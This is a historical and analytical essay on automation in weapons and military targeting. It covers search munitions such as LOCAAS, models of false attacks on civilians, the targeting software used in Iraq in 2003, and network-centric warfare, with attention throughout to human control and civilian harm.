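Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile with a small radar in its nose. Its software compares the radar echoes from the ground with those expected from armoured vehicles. The aircraft's crew can confine the search to a box on the map, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no match there. British forces in Afghanistan later wanted a person to pick out each vehicle, so the manufacturer added a second mode in 2008. In this mode, the missile follows a laser spot that someone holds on the target.

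CAPTOR was an American deep-water mine, a homing torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. Underwater microphones detected passing vessels. Its electronics filtered out surface ships and released the torpedo if the sound matched a submarine's.

| Weapon | Who set the search area | How long a search could last | Service and use by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Operators, before launch | Hours | In service with Israel and several foreign buyers; no well-documented use in combat |
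| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | Aircrew, by choosing where to drop it | Seconds | In service; American aircraft dropped it on Iraqi vehicles in 2003 |
| Brimstone | Aircrew or planners, before launch | Part of one short flight | In British service from 2005; no known use in combat |
| CAPTOR | The force that laid the mine | Months | In service from 1979, leaving it by the early 2000s; never used in combat |

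The length of the search matters because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. A crew that drops a Sensor Fuzed Weapon on a column has usually just seen or heard about the column, and the same vehicles will probably still be on the road a few seconds later. It is therefore reasonable to say that a person selected that specific group of targets. This argument is much weaker for a Harpy that has been searching for over an hour, and it hardly applies to a mine laid months earlier.

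### LOCAAS and the hunt for Scuds

The most ambitious search weapon of the period, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), never entered service. Lockheed Martin developed it for the US Air Force from the 1990s. The jet-powered missile was about 80 centimetres long and was designed to fly over an area and recognise vehicles by their shape.

The Air Force wanted such a weapon largely because of Iraq's Scud missiles. In 1991 the launchers came out of hiding, fired and disappeared. According to Watts, allied aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 100 launchers, perhaps four times as many as Iraq owned, but researchers later could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed even one.

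*Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001), a master's thesis by an Air Force captain, describes how search munitions might be better at finding mobile launchers. A satellite detects the launch and passes rough coordinates to a control aircraft, which sends a patrolling aircraft to release the munitions. Meanwhile the launcher drives away, and the area that might contain it grows with the square of the elapsed time. A launcher travelling at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 20 square kilometres after 5 minutes, and about 79 after 10. Several cheap munitions could search such an area simultaneously.

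LOCAAS carried a laser radar, which sends out pulses of light and times their echoes to build a three-dimensional image. Its automatic target recognition software matched objects in the image against stored target shapes, then chose where to hit the vehicle and how to detonate the warhead. *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a charge that could form a long metal rod to pierce heavy armour, a slug that flew stably over a longer distance, or a spray of fragments for soft targets such as trucks.

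The best-known demonstration, in the late 1990s, used an early version with no engine. Warwick, a journalist at Flight International, reported that a Cessna released it about 1.8 kilometres from an array of targets, and that it selected a Scud launcher from among tanks. It carried no warhead, but the company said it would have scored a direct hit.

This was an achievement for the software of the time, and Watts reports that recognition, which everyone expected to be the hardest part, went surprisingly well. But it was only one flight on a test range. A row of civilian lorries would have made the test harder, because a Scud launcher is a very long eight-wheeled truck and its shape differs a good deal from a tank's.

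### How often would it attack the wrong thing?

A search munition can be used only once, so an attack on a rock, a decoy or a bus ends its search for the real target. Jacques (2002), at the Air Force Institute of Technology, worked out the consequences in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*.

Let *a* be the average number of objects per square kilometre that the software would wrongly attack, and let *A* be the area to search. If such objects lie at random, the chance of sweeping an area *x* without a false attack is exp(−*ax*). In an area with no real target, the chance of at least one false attack is then

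1 − exp(−*aA*).

Now add one real target, equally likely to be anywhere. If the munition comes to it after sweeping an area *x*, it must first have got through *x* without a false attack. Averaging exp(−*ax*) over every position from 0 to *A* gives the chance that the munition reaches the target at all:

(1 − exp(−*aA*)) / (*aA*).

Suppose *a* is 0.01, or one false attack per 100 square kilometres on average, and *A* is 50 square kilometres, the search area Watts gives as the goal for each LOCAAS. With no real target present, the munition has a 39% chance of making a false attack. With one real target present, it has a 79% chance of reaching that target before making a false attack. It must then recognise the target and destroy it. Jacques assumes an 80% chance of each in one of his examples, and the last column of the table uses those figures.

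| False attacks per square km (*a*) | False attack if there is no target | Reaches a single target first | Destroys that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 98% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 79% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 20% | 13% |

The false-attack rate is the density of confusing objects multiplied by the chance that the software misjudges one of them, so it depends on where the weapon searches as well as on its software. A rate of 0.01 per square kilometre could mean one confusing object per square kilometre and one mistake in 100. If the same software flew over a town with 100 such vehicles per square kilometre, the rate would be 1, and the chance of a false attack within the first square kilometre would be 63%. Jacques notes that the rate would be much higher in a search for a command van near a highway intersection than in a search for a Scud launcher in the desert.

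The munition's performance also depends on the density of real targets. With a false-attack rate of 0.01 and an 80% chance of recognition, it attacks a real target 88% of the time when there is one target per 10 square kilometres, but only 63% of the time when there is a single target in 50 square kilometres. LOCAAS would therefore have worked better against an armoured division than against a lone launcher, although hunting lone launchers was one of the main arguments for building it.

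One remedy was to send more munitions. If four divide the 50 square kilometres, the chance that the right one reaches the target rises from 79% to 94%. But in an area without a target, the expected number of false attacks also rises, from 0.39 to 0.47, because the other three keep searching after one has attacked by mistake. Sending four would therefore destroy more launchers but slightly increase the danger to people who live in the area.

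Munitions could also share information. Gillen simulated a scheme in which a munition that found a target called in others to help destroy it. This made up for weak warheads but not for a high false-attack rate, since a munition that mistook a truck for a launcher could send the others to the same place. An earlier RAND study of swarming weapons reported better results, but it left out civilian vehicles and clutter. In other Air Force simulations, a second munition examined an object before an attack, which reduced the errors. Even so, Jacques warned against treating the two looks as independent. Munitions that fly the same path see an object from the same side and tend to make the same mistake, much as interference may have misled neighbouring Patriot batteries in 2003.

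### Would recognition software have spared civilians?

The Air Force presented LOCAAS partly as a way to protect civilians. FAS's *LOCAAS Meets Warfighter Needs*, a slide from a briefing to industry, lists less collateral damage among the weapon's benefits. The programme's stated objective included distinguishing targets from non-combatants.

A LOCAAS attack on the right vehicle would probably have harmed fewer bystanders than the alternatives. The warhead held less than 8 kilograms of explosive and metal, compared with hundreds of kilograms for an ordinary bomb, and the weapon aimed at a particular point on a vehicle. If a launcher had driven off and nothing else matched, LOCAAS would not attack, whereas a bomb aimed at the old coordinates would still fall on them.

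Identifying the right vehicle was difficult. Another slide from the same briefing, FAS's *LOCAAS Evolution Continued*, states that wide-area search would need advanced algorithms to limit false alarms. Engineers describe such errors with a confusion matrix, a table that gives the chance that the software labels each kind of object as each other kind or correctly as itself. Gillen's matrix reflects the greater resemblance of a bus or cargo truck to a low-priority military target than to a tank. At an assumed accuracy of 90%, his formulas give a civilian vehicle a 5% chance of being labelled a low-priority target and a 2.5% chance of being labelled a high-priority one, so the munition would attack about one in 13 of the civilian vehicles it came across. These figures come from modelling assumptions rather than measurements.

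Jacques also points out that software can label an object a civilian bus only if someone has given it a description of a bus. Without one, it can only compare the bus with its military targets and treat it as clutter if it doesn't match. Engineers could add civilian templates, but they would need a long list to cover every lorry, tractor and coach in a foreign country.

A stricter threshold for a match accepts fewer innocent objects but misses more real targets that are partly hidden by trees or netting. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Search* (Rosario, 2007) derives a schedule for changing the threshold during the flight to maximise the chance of attacking the target. If that is the only goal, a munition that is nearly out of fuel should accept more doubtful matches, because it has little time left to find a better one. However, mistakenly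 attacking a civilian vehicle such as a bus would be just as harmful then as earlier in the flight.

Decoys exploit the same weakness. A laser radar measures shape, so a plywood launcher of the right size could draw an attack. That would waste a munition, and might kill people if an enemy had put the decoy in a village. Shape also does not show whether a crew has surrendered, or whether a militia or a farmer is driving a truck. Better images could reduce confusion between a bus and a launcher, but an image of a truck's exterior would not establish who was using it.

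Flight tests of the finished weapon were also too few to establish the false-attack rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01 per square kilometre, testers need to sweep about 300 square kilometres without a false alarm, because at a rate of 0.01 the chance of seeing none over that area is exp(−3), or about 5%. They can do this more cheaply with a seeker fixed to an ordinary aircraft, and the Air Force planned such trials in several locations. The result would still apply only to terrain and traffic like those in the trial.

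### Why Lockheed Martin added an operator

The sources give several reasons for adding an operator, some of which conflict. In *United States Air Force Precision Engagement against Mobile Targets* (2001), Kosan, an Air Force major who had worked on weapons development, argued for keeping a person in the loop because of concerns about civilian casualties and accountability. His main example was the 1999 war over Kosovo, where Serbian forces had mixed with refugees because they knew NATO wanted to avoid killing civilians. Kosan thought political leaders would demand someone to hold responsible for a bad strike, and that autonomous weapons might make such strikes more likely. He criticised the Air Force for investing in autonomous weapons while cutting back on weapons that a person could guide.

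The Air Force at first gave different reasons for the LOCAAS data link. Its 2003 budget document, *Conventional Weapons Technology*, says the link would help munitions attack together and report damage to headquarters, but doesn't mention a human veto. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that the programme's future might depend on a "man-in-the-loop", even though it had become the service's top priority in weapons development. *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS*, a 2006 entry in an online directory of American missiles, gives the most direct explanation, stating that the company added a two-way satellite link because an attack without the option of human intervention was undesirable in many tactical situations.

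These reasons are compatible, because the same link can help a munition find a better target and let a person call off a bad attack. The final test mostly demonstrated the first use. SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005), based on the company's announcement, reported that an aircraft released a LOCAAS over a Florida range on 21 October 2005. It flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes while its laser radar searched for targets and reported them. An Air Force operator with a laptop then redirected it to a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range, whose position came from simulated surveillance aircraft. Three simulated munitions joined the attack.

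Lockheed Martin called this an "operator-in-the-loop" test. The operator could also send commands to break off or abort, but the announcement doesn't say whether LOCAAS would have waited for approval if the operator had sent nothing. If it would have attacked anyway, the operator was on the loop rather than in it. The announcement describes a map showing the positions of detected targets but doesn't mention a picture from the seeker. An operator with only the map would have had to decide whether to trust a symbol with little other information, much as a Patriot crew did.

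The Air Force didn't buy the weapon. Watts wrote in March 2007 that the service seemed ready to abandon LOCAAS, and he blamed senior officers' cultural reluctance to accept a truly autonomous weapon. *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, an entry in Military Periscope's weapons database, lists the programme as cancelled. Watts may be right, but the operator link should have removed part of the officers' objection, and the Air Force still didn't go ahead. Cost was probably also a factor. The original goal was $33,000 per munition in 1998 prices, but by late 2005 the programme manager expected about $75,000. Watts thought even $100,000 would be a bargain if the recognition software was reliable. A Tomahawk cost far more, at $1.965 million, according to a briefing published by the NDIA, an American defence-industry association. But a buyer of LOCAAS would have had to trust the software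 to pick the right truck, whereas a Tomahawk's planners knew which building it would hit.

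## What did software do when people chose the targets?

In most air and artillery attacks of the period, people chose the target and the weapon only had to hit it. Software still did much of the preparation. It listed which aircraft and guns were available, matched munitions to targets, predicted damage to nearby buildings and put urgent missions ahead of others. An officer who approved a strike therefore usually chose from options that a program had already filtered, ranked and timed. The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides good evidence on whether this helped, because officers, journalists and human-rights investigators all described how the process worked.

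### The daily plan

In an air campaign, a daily document called the air tasking order assigns aircraft and weapons to targets. By the late 1990s it was several hundred pages long, according to Route Fifty's *DOD task order system is ready for Iraq air strikes* (1998). Planners had once drafted it with grease pencils on butcher paper, but by then they used workstations that drew on databases of aircraft, weapons, terrain and targets.

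For the invasion, the US Air Force added the master air attack plan toolkit, according to Space Daily's *Software Improves Accuracy, Quickens Air War Planning* (2003). Planners dragged aircraft and munitions together on a screen to make a strike package, then assigned the package to a target. Colonel Jon Krenkel, who led the Air Force unit behind the toolkit, said in Route Fifty's *Service takes aim with air-planning app* (2003) that it halved planning time. People still picked the targets, based on what the overall commander wanted to achieve in the next two or three days.

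The targeting cycle remained slow even though drafting was faster. The Third Infantry Division, which led the Army's advance on Baghdad, complained in its after-action report that 72 to 96 hours passed between nominating a target and attacking it, with no way to update the target during that time. Aircraft once attacked 200 empty revetments, the earth shelters that protect vehicles. The division was criticising another service, but the Air Force itself relied heavily on late changes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Baghdad Strikes* (2003), only 36% of the targets for its B-1B bombers came from the tasking order, and controllers assigned the rest later, often while the bombers were in flight.

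### A strike in 47 minutes

The Air Force calls an attack on a fleeting target "time-sensitive targeting". In 2003 a cell of 25 people at the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia handled such attacks. Its main tool was the Automated Deep Operations Coordination System (ADOCS), which began as a Pentagon research project. Nextgov's *Online tools help quick strike* (2003) reported that staff had previously coordinated these strikes by telephone. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, by an Air Force sergeant named Orban, described how an officer could now mark a radar truck on a map and call up satellite photographs and information on the aircraft already in the air and the weapons available. The officers in the cell then decided whether to attack, when and with what.

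Erwin, a defence journalist, reported that US Central Command took an experimental program, the Joint Time Sensitive Targeting Manager, to Iraq although nobody had yet used it in live operations. Commanders had no other system that could both speed up coordination and give all the services the same picture of the battlefield.

On 7 April 2003 a B-1B dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on the al-Mansur district of Baghdad to try to kill Saddam Hussein. The table combines accounts from the magazine and Human Rights Watch, which sent investigators to Iraq after the invasion, and adds the tools the cell normally had.

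| Step | What machines supplied | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Reportedly, the position of a satellite phone | That Saddam Hussein might be there |
| Assessment | Imagery, maps, lists of aircraft and weapons | Whether to attack, which took most of the 47 minutes |
| Location | Imagery for the mapping agency in the United States | Which coordinates to aim at |
| Civilian risk | Models that could predict blast damage within minutes | How much analysis was enough |
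| Aircraft | A display of what was in the air | To send the B-1B over western Iraq |
| Release | Satellite guidance to the stored coordinates | The crew entered the coordinates and dropped the bombs, 12 minutes after receiving the order |

The bombs fell where the planners wanted them, but they killed about 18 civilians and not Saddam Hussein. The magazine says that informants had seen him enter a restaurant, while Human Rights Watch reports that the tip came from an intercepted phone and that an informant confirmed it. The phone's manufacturer claimed accuracy only to within 100 metres, so the caller could have been anywhere in an area of about 31,400 square metres. Half of all bombs of this type land within 13 metres of the aimpoint, a circle of about 530 square metres. The guidance computer steers the bomb to the coordinates entered, however doubtful they are, so the bomb's accuracy could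 not make up for the uncertainty about the caller's location.

### How Bugsplat predicted the damage

Planners had traditionally drawn a circle around a target to show the reach of a blast, then looked for civilians inside it. Bugsplat, a program the military approved in late 2002, instead predicted an irregular shape, and got its name because the shapes looked like squashed insects. The Seattle Times' *'Bugsplat' computer program aims to limit civilian deaths at targets* (2003) lists the program's main inputs as the type and size of the bomb, the aircraft and its altitude, and the terrain or buildings at the target.

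Analysts could then change the attack and run the program again. A Pentagon briefing, *Targeting and Collateral Damage* (2003), lists five ways to reduce the harm: a smaller weapon, a different fuse, another aimpoint, a restricted angle of attack, or a time when few people are about. In its example, a headquarters stands beside civilian housing, and such changes reduce the risk of the attack from high to low. A delayed fuse, as used in the al-Mansur bombs, lets a bomb bury itself before it explodes.

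To estimate deaths from a blast pattern, analysts must also estimate how many people are inside it. In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies the number of people expected in each building by the chance that the bomb kills each of them. Suppose the pattern covers an office block and half the people inside would die. The estimate is 40 deaths by day, when 80 people are there, but 5 at night, when there are 10. The physics is the same in both cases, so the estimate depends almost entirely on what analysts know about the building's use. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) quotes a sergeant on the targeting team, who called the work "not a true science" and said that staff could learn it only on the job.

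Bugsplat took five to ten minutes to run. If the result left doubts, planners could send the case to the software's developers in Virginia for a deeper analysis, which took at least four hours. The officers who planned the al-Mansur strike had time only for the quick calculation. A Defense Department official told Human Rights Watch that time pressure had made the estimate for that strike inadequate.

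### The 30-civilian threshold

Commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved all of them, according to a July 2003 newspaper report reposted by CASI, a British group that had campaigned against sanctions on Iraq. The report puts the total for the war at about 20,000 strikes, so roughly one in 400 needed his approval.

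A Central Command official gave Human Rights Watch different figures. Staff started with more than 11,000 aimpoints, discarded many and altered others to reduce the damage, and were left with 24 to 28 targets of particular concern. They briefed these up to President Bush, and American forces hit 20 of them. The two accounts may describe different lists, perhaps because the shorter one covered only targets planned before the war. The 100% approval rate could mean that Rumsfeld approved proposals automatically, or that officers had already dropped the ones he might have refused.

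The threshold applied to each strike separately, so a hundred strikes expected to kill 20 civilians each could have gone ahead without Rumsfeld's approval, despite a combined estimate of 2,000 deaths. It also gave planners a reason to bring an estimate down to 30. They could do so by choosing a smaller bomb, which would save lives, or by assuming that fewer people were at home, which would change only the estimate. There is no evidence that anyone in 2003 manipulated the assumptions this way, but an official who saw only the final number would have found it hard to tell.

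### What the number left out

On 5 April American aircraft attacked a house in Basra to kill Ali Hassan al-Majid, the general known as "Chemical Ali". Residents said the first bomb missed and hit a road a few hundred metres away, and a crater there supports their account. A prediction centred on the intended aimpoint would not have covered that road. Another bomb destroyed the house and those on either side, killing 17 civilians. In one of these houses, 13 members of a family had gathered in a room reinforced with concrete, and 10 of them died. An estimate based on how many people normally lived there would probably have been too low. Al-Majid survived, and coalition forces captured him in August.

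The most important omission was the chance that the target was there at all. The United States launched 50 strikes against Iraqi leaders and killed none of the people it was aiming at. If each strike had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of 50 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)^50.

This falls below 5% when *p* is above about 6%, so the true success rate was probably lower than that. The four leadership strikes that Human Rights Watch investigated killed 42 civilians, or about 10 per strike. At that average and a 6% success rate, the United States would have killed about 170 civilians for every leader it killed. The four strikes may not have been typical, and the chance of success surely varied from strike to strike. But 10 expected deaths can look acceptable to a commander who thinks the target is probably in the building, and the damage estimate contained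 nothing to correct that belief.

### An artillery mission

The Army's main artillery program was the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). Its maker, Raytheon, describes it in AFCEA's *Gunnery Tool Hits the Mark* as a "rules-based expert system" that analyses targets and recommends how to attack them. It ranks reported targets by the priorities that officers have set, lists the guns, rockets and aircraft that could attack each one, and highlights areas where certain weapons are restricted. Nextgov's *Old Army tech shines in Iraq* (2003) reports that soldiers in Iraq took an average of four and a half minutes to destroy a target after first seeing it. The general in charge of artillery training thought this was still too slow.

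The Third Infantry Division's report describes how the division attacked Iraqi guns that had just fired. A radar tracked the incoming shell and calculated where it had come from and where it would land. Soldiers at the division's forward command post plotted both points in ADOCS, first against a "no-strike list" of protected sites and then against overhead imagery. If the gun was in a built-up area or within 500 metres of a protected site, they checked whether its shells were landing on or near American troops, and consulted a military lawyer about how to respond. If the attack was likely to harm civilians, they needed approval from the corps, the next headquarters up. Their order of preference for weapons put guided bombs first and rockets last.

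The artillery headquarters sent each mission to the rocket launchers marked "at my command" before anyone had cleared it. The crews prepared and then waited for the order to fire. This saved at least five minutes per engagement and kept the decision with a person, because no rocket would fire without clearance. By default, Patriot instead fired as soon as a launcher was ready, according to Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. For the Army's longer-range missiles, a computer chose which platoon would fire if no officer had named one.

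Later in the war, the division let the brigade that controlled the ground clear these missions. This saved a few more minutes by bypassing the forward command post, but the lawyer worked at that post, so some attacks may have gone ahead without legal advice.

The Army reported no cases of artillery fire on friendly troops and credited AFATDS with helping to prevent it. Civilians fared worse. Human Rights Watch found that ground-fired cluster munitions were a major cause of civilian casualties, and the division's rockets carried only cluster munitions. The checks evidently did not prevent these casualties, though it is unclear how many of the attacks that caused them had gone through every check.

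### Did the software improve people's decisions?

The best evidence that Bugsplat reduced civilian harm concerns targets planned in advance. Human Rights Watch, which is independent of the Pentagon, found that damage estimation had mostly worked well for these targets and that most bombing had done little harm to civilians. Before the war, Sarah Sewall, then directing a Harvard study of civilian suffering in war, had warned that using Bugsplat would be "learn as you go". In a later study for the Air Force, she judged that modern American-led air campaigns cause surprisingly few civilian casualties by historical standards. But she did not credit technology alone, and neither source provides a way to separate the effect of Bugsplat from that of guided bombs, night attacks or careful legal review.

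The argument that software narrowed people's judgement starts with the incentives it created. Brigadier General Charles Dunlap, an Air Force lawyer, told The Seattle Times that commanders could not "abdicate to computers". He also expected the programs to make commanders more accountable, since anyone who departed from a program's advice would have to explain why. But a commander who follows the advice may never have to explain anything, and so has a reason to follow it even when it seems wrong. Later experiments on automation bias examined this kind of deference directly. Bugsplat could also encourage larger attacks, because a commander who trusted the predicted shape might order a bigger bomb than the old circle would have allowed.

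Faster tools also encouraged hastier strikes. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Killings Would Be Minimal, Defense Officials Say* reported complaints within the Air Force that vetting had slowed attacks in Afghanistan and, by some accounts, had let the Taliban's leader escape. An Air Force review of that war found no mechanism for measuring how well time-sensitive targeting worked, and recommended studying how far the technology was driving doctrine. In Iraq, a Central Command official called the assessment of completed strikes "broken", and attacks on leaders continued although none succeeded. Marc Garlasco, who had run Bugsplat at the Pentagon before investigating the results for Human Rights Watch, said in Mother Jones' *The U.S. Military’s Assassination Problem* (2008) that hunting people with 2,000-pound bombs was much harder than most realised.

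The software probably did more good than harm for planned targets. In the leadership strikes, the worst errors were in the intelligence. At al-Mansur, the officers spent most of the 47 minutes debating whether to attack, rather than simply accepting a computer's suggestion. But their tools gave them detailed information about aircraft, bombs and blast and very little help in judging whether Saddam Hussein was in the building, and it is easy to give too much weight to questions that can be answered with numbers.

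### Targeting aids in 2025 and 2026

Some newer systems help choose targets. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, discusses two of them, Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used in Gaza. Journalists who spoke to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers reported that the military relied heavily on target lists produced with AI, and that officers approved some of Lavender's recommendations after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes these figures and calls Lavender a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. As in 2003, a person gives the final approval, often quickly, and a wrong input can make a careful attack pointless. But the newer software proposes who or what to attack, potentially on a much larger scale, whereas in 2003 informants and analysts put forward a target and programs mostly worked out how to hit it.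 The article also points out that a commander may have to rely on an ally's model without being able to audit it fully, while an artillery officer in 2003 could in principle look up the rule behind a recommendation. It cites a 2025 analysis by Peter Layton, who argues that such systems favour what is easy to quantify and push their users towards action.

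## What did military networks do without human direction?

The targeting cells of 2003 depended on information from elsewhere, such as radar tracks, photographs and the positions of friendly troops. Computers did much of the work of moving this information. They chose the route each message took from radio to radio, and some of them combined reports from several radars into a single picture. Some military writers of the time thought such networks would change who gave the orders, as well as improve communications.

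### Cebrowski and Garstka's proposal

In January 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a civilian adviser to the Joint Staff, published an article on "network-centric warfare" in the US Naval Institute's magazine. They wanted the armed forces to shift their attention "from the platform to the network", a phrase quoted in PRIO's *Rethinking and Revising the Theory of Network-centric Warfare*. A platform is a ship, aircraft or tank. Traditionally, each platform relied mostly on its own sensors in combat, but in a network each could also use what the others detected.

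The two men expected this to speed up decisions. Cebrowski (1997), in *Statement of Vice Admiral A. K. Cebrowski*, had already told Congress that networks would flatten the hierarchy and turn war from a series of steps, with a pause for each decision, into a continuous process. He cited a recent crisis in the Taiwan Strait, when email and video meetings shortened planning, and an analysis in which networked anti-radar missiles destroyed the most targets early in a campaign.

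They also expected units to coordinate themselves, which they called self-synchronisation. *Self-Synchronization, the Future Joint Force and the United States Army's Objective Force* (Costanza, 2003) quotes their definition, in which a well-informed force organises its activities from the bottom up, guided by the commander's intent and rules of engagement, without waiting for detailed orders. "Without human direction" here means without direction from above. Lieutenants and tank crews make the decisions, and the network only gives them information.

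According to AFCEA's summary, a 2001 Pentagon report to Congress set out the idea as a chain of claims: networking improves information sharing, sharing gives everyone a better picture, the picture lets units coordinate themselves, and all this makes missions much more effective. Engineers can test the first link in a laboratory, but the last depends on how people behave and what the enemy does. Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps objected early to the reasoning behind such claims. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, he pointed out that Cebrowski and Garstka had relied on business studies to argue that networked forces would dominate any opponent. Retailers, unlike armed forces, rarely face opponents who jam their communications or attack their staff.

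### Adams and the army as a swarm

In *The Real Military Revolution*, Adams (2000), a retired army officer, thought the Army had misunderstood the digital networks it was buying. The Army expected faster communications and more accurate artillery, but Adams predicted that the networks would break down its hierarchy by giving a tank crew as much information as its commander had. His main example was Land Warrior, a set of radios, a computer and a helmet display for individual soldiers, which the Army was then testing.

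Adams's argument drew on complexity theory, the study of systems whose overall behaviour arises from many local interactions. The computer scientist Craig Reynolds had simulated birds that followed three rules: keep your distance from others, match their speed and direction, and head for the middle of the group. The birds formed a flock and flowed around obstacles without a leader. Adams suggested that networked soldiers might develop similar rules, such as staying in contact, moving directly towards the objective and avoiding being killed. Fights in a city would change too fast for a headquarters to direct, so squads would have to decide for themselves.

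Adams gave the disadvantages as much space as the benefits. A swarm adapts quickly and survives losses, but it wastes resources and is hard to predict, understand or control. He compared commanding one to driving a herd, and he expected even commanders of small units to be "flooded with data". He still thought self-organisation was inevitable once the networks existed, and said leaders could only guide it.

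That last step is doubtful. No one can order simulated birds to stop, but an army can court-martial soldiers who disobey, and the network that informs a squad also lets a general watch it and give it orders. Better communications could therefore strengthen central control as easily as weaken it. Units can also organise themselves without a digital network. Costanza describes the US 4th Armored Division, which regrouped repeatedly during its advance across France in 1944, and credits its common purpose, simple rules and the trust its soldiers had built in training. Adams was still writing about people who decide for themselves, and turned to machines that might replace them in an article the following year.

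### One ship's radar, another ship's missile

The US Navy already had a working example. According to National Academies' *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000), the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) was probably what first stimulated the broad interest in network-centric operations. It links ships, and later also radar aircraft, so that they can defend one another against aircraft and missiles. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), an article from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system, explains how it works:

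1. An operator on one ship starts the network. Each ship's antenna searches for the others, and all the computers then work out the same timetable for who transmits to whom.
2. Each ship sends its raw radar measurements, including range, bearing and elevation, instead of finished tracks.
3. A processor on every ship corrects for differences in the sensors' alignment and combines the measurements into one composite track for each object.
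4. The processors classify the track by shared rules, which consider its speed, its position relative to borders and air routes, and its reply to an IFF query.
5. If the track looks threatening and a ship's own radar has not found it, the ship's combat system can automatically point the radar at the right place.
6. A ship can launch a missile and guide it with another ship's measurements, even if its own radar never detects the target.

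In step 3, more accurate sensors count for more. The simplest method is to weight each measurement by one over the square of its typical error. Suppose one radar puts an aircraft at 10,000 metres with a typical error of 20 metres, and another puts it at 10,040 with an error of 60. The first gets nine times the weight, so the combined estimate is 10,004 metres, with a typical error of about 19. The gain in accuracy is small here, but the second radar also keeps the track going if the better one loses the aircraft behind a cliff.

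The sixth step gives a ship more time. Suppose a ship's own radar would give it 83 seconds' warning of a missile flying at 300 metres a second. If a second ship, 20 kilometres closer to the threat, detects the missile that much farther out, the first ship has about 150 seconds. People can still position the ships to make the most of this. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes a planning tool that shows commanders where up to eight cruisers could engage low-flying missiles using each other's data.

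The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) left the decision to fire to each ship's combat system, which acted according to the mode its officers had selected. CEC could also recommend which unit should fire at which target. But the laboratory described the merging of sensor data as "essentially transparent" to operators, and presented the fact that it needed no extra crew as an advantage.

### A shared map of friendly vehicles

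Blue Force Tracking, which the US Army fitted to more than a thousand vehicles and aircraft for the invasion of Iraq, did much less processing. A satellite-navigation receiver worked out a vehicle's position, and a transmitter sent it through a communications satellite to a ground station. The station combined the reports and sent them back out, and a computer in each equipped vehicle drew the others as blue symbols on a map. Crews could exchange short text messages and type in the positions of enemies they had seen, which appeared in red.

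Each equipped vehicle reported its own identity, so the system did not have to infer who was friendly. A blue symbol was therefore very likely to be a friend, but a vehicle without one could be either an enemy or a friendly truck that lacked the equipment. Symbols also went out of date between reports. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be more than 1.3 kilometres from a symbol that was two minutes old. The positions were accurate enough to find a neighbouring battalion, but not to decide whether to fire at a shape across a field.

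### Radios that repaired their own routes

In a mesh network, each radio can pass on messages for the others, and the radios find routes among themselves without a fixed central station. In 2005, Kurzweil described these self-organising networks as army prototypes.

Suppose that among five radios, A to E, only these pairs are within range of each other: A–B, B–E, A–C, C–D and D–E. A has a message to send to E. E regularly broadcasts its presence, and B and D, which receive this broadcast directly, record that E is one hop away. They broadcast this in turn, so A records a two-hop route to E through B, and C records one through D. A also receives C's broadcast, but the route through C would take three hops, so A uses B.

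Then a shell destroys B. After A has missed several of B's regular signals, it deletes the route and adopts the one through C.

| Radio | Route to E before the loss | Route to E after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | Through B, 2 hops | Through C, 3 hops |
| B | Direct, 1 hop | Destroyed |
| C | Through D, 2 hops | Through D, 2 hops |
| D | Direct, 1 hop | Direct, 1 hop |

Nobody had to notice the loss or choose the new route. If each of the three relays has a 10% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the route that uses only relay B has a 90% chance of surviving, and there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the two routes survives. The true figure could be lower because a jammer or a hill may block both routes at once.

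The procedure can also send messages in a loop. If D is lost as well, C has no route to E, but it may still receive A's old announcement of a three-hop route, which runs through C. If C uses that route, A and C pass messages back and forth until the error clears. Designers can prevent this by numbering the announcements so that radios ignore old ones. Software cannot restore the connection to E until someone moves another radio into the gap.

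CEC used the same principle at sea. When two ships lost contact, all the others revised their timetables identically and sent data around the broken link. According to the laboratory's article, operators only had to switch the system on or off.

### Routing a message and making a track

Few people objected to letting machines choose routes for messages. A bad route can delay or lose a message, but it doesn't change the contents, and the sender can often tell that something is wrong. When capacity is short, the network must send some messages before others. That choice has consequences, but officers can set the priorities beforehand.

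Merging reports is different because an error can look like correct data on the screen. The computer must first decide whether two measurements come from the same aircraft. If it wrongly separates them, one aircraft appears on the screen as two. If it wrongly joins them, an airliner and a fighter may appear as a single track, with whatever identity the rules assign. The officer who decides whether to fire did not make these choices and may not know that the computer made any.

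Shared rules also spread errors. If two ships classify an aircraft independently and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly calling it hostile, both will make the mistake about 1% of the time. If they apply the same rule to the same composite track, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence that the classification is correct. The CEC article presents the common rules as a benefit, which they are when ships would otherwise contradict each other. It also says that operators could call up the contributing sensors, the track's history and the rules in use, so an officer with enough time and a reason to doubt a track could check it.

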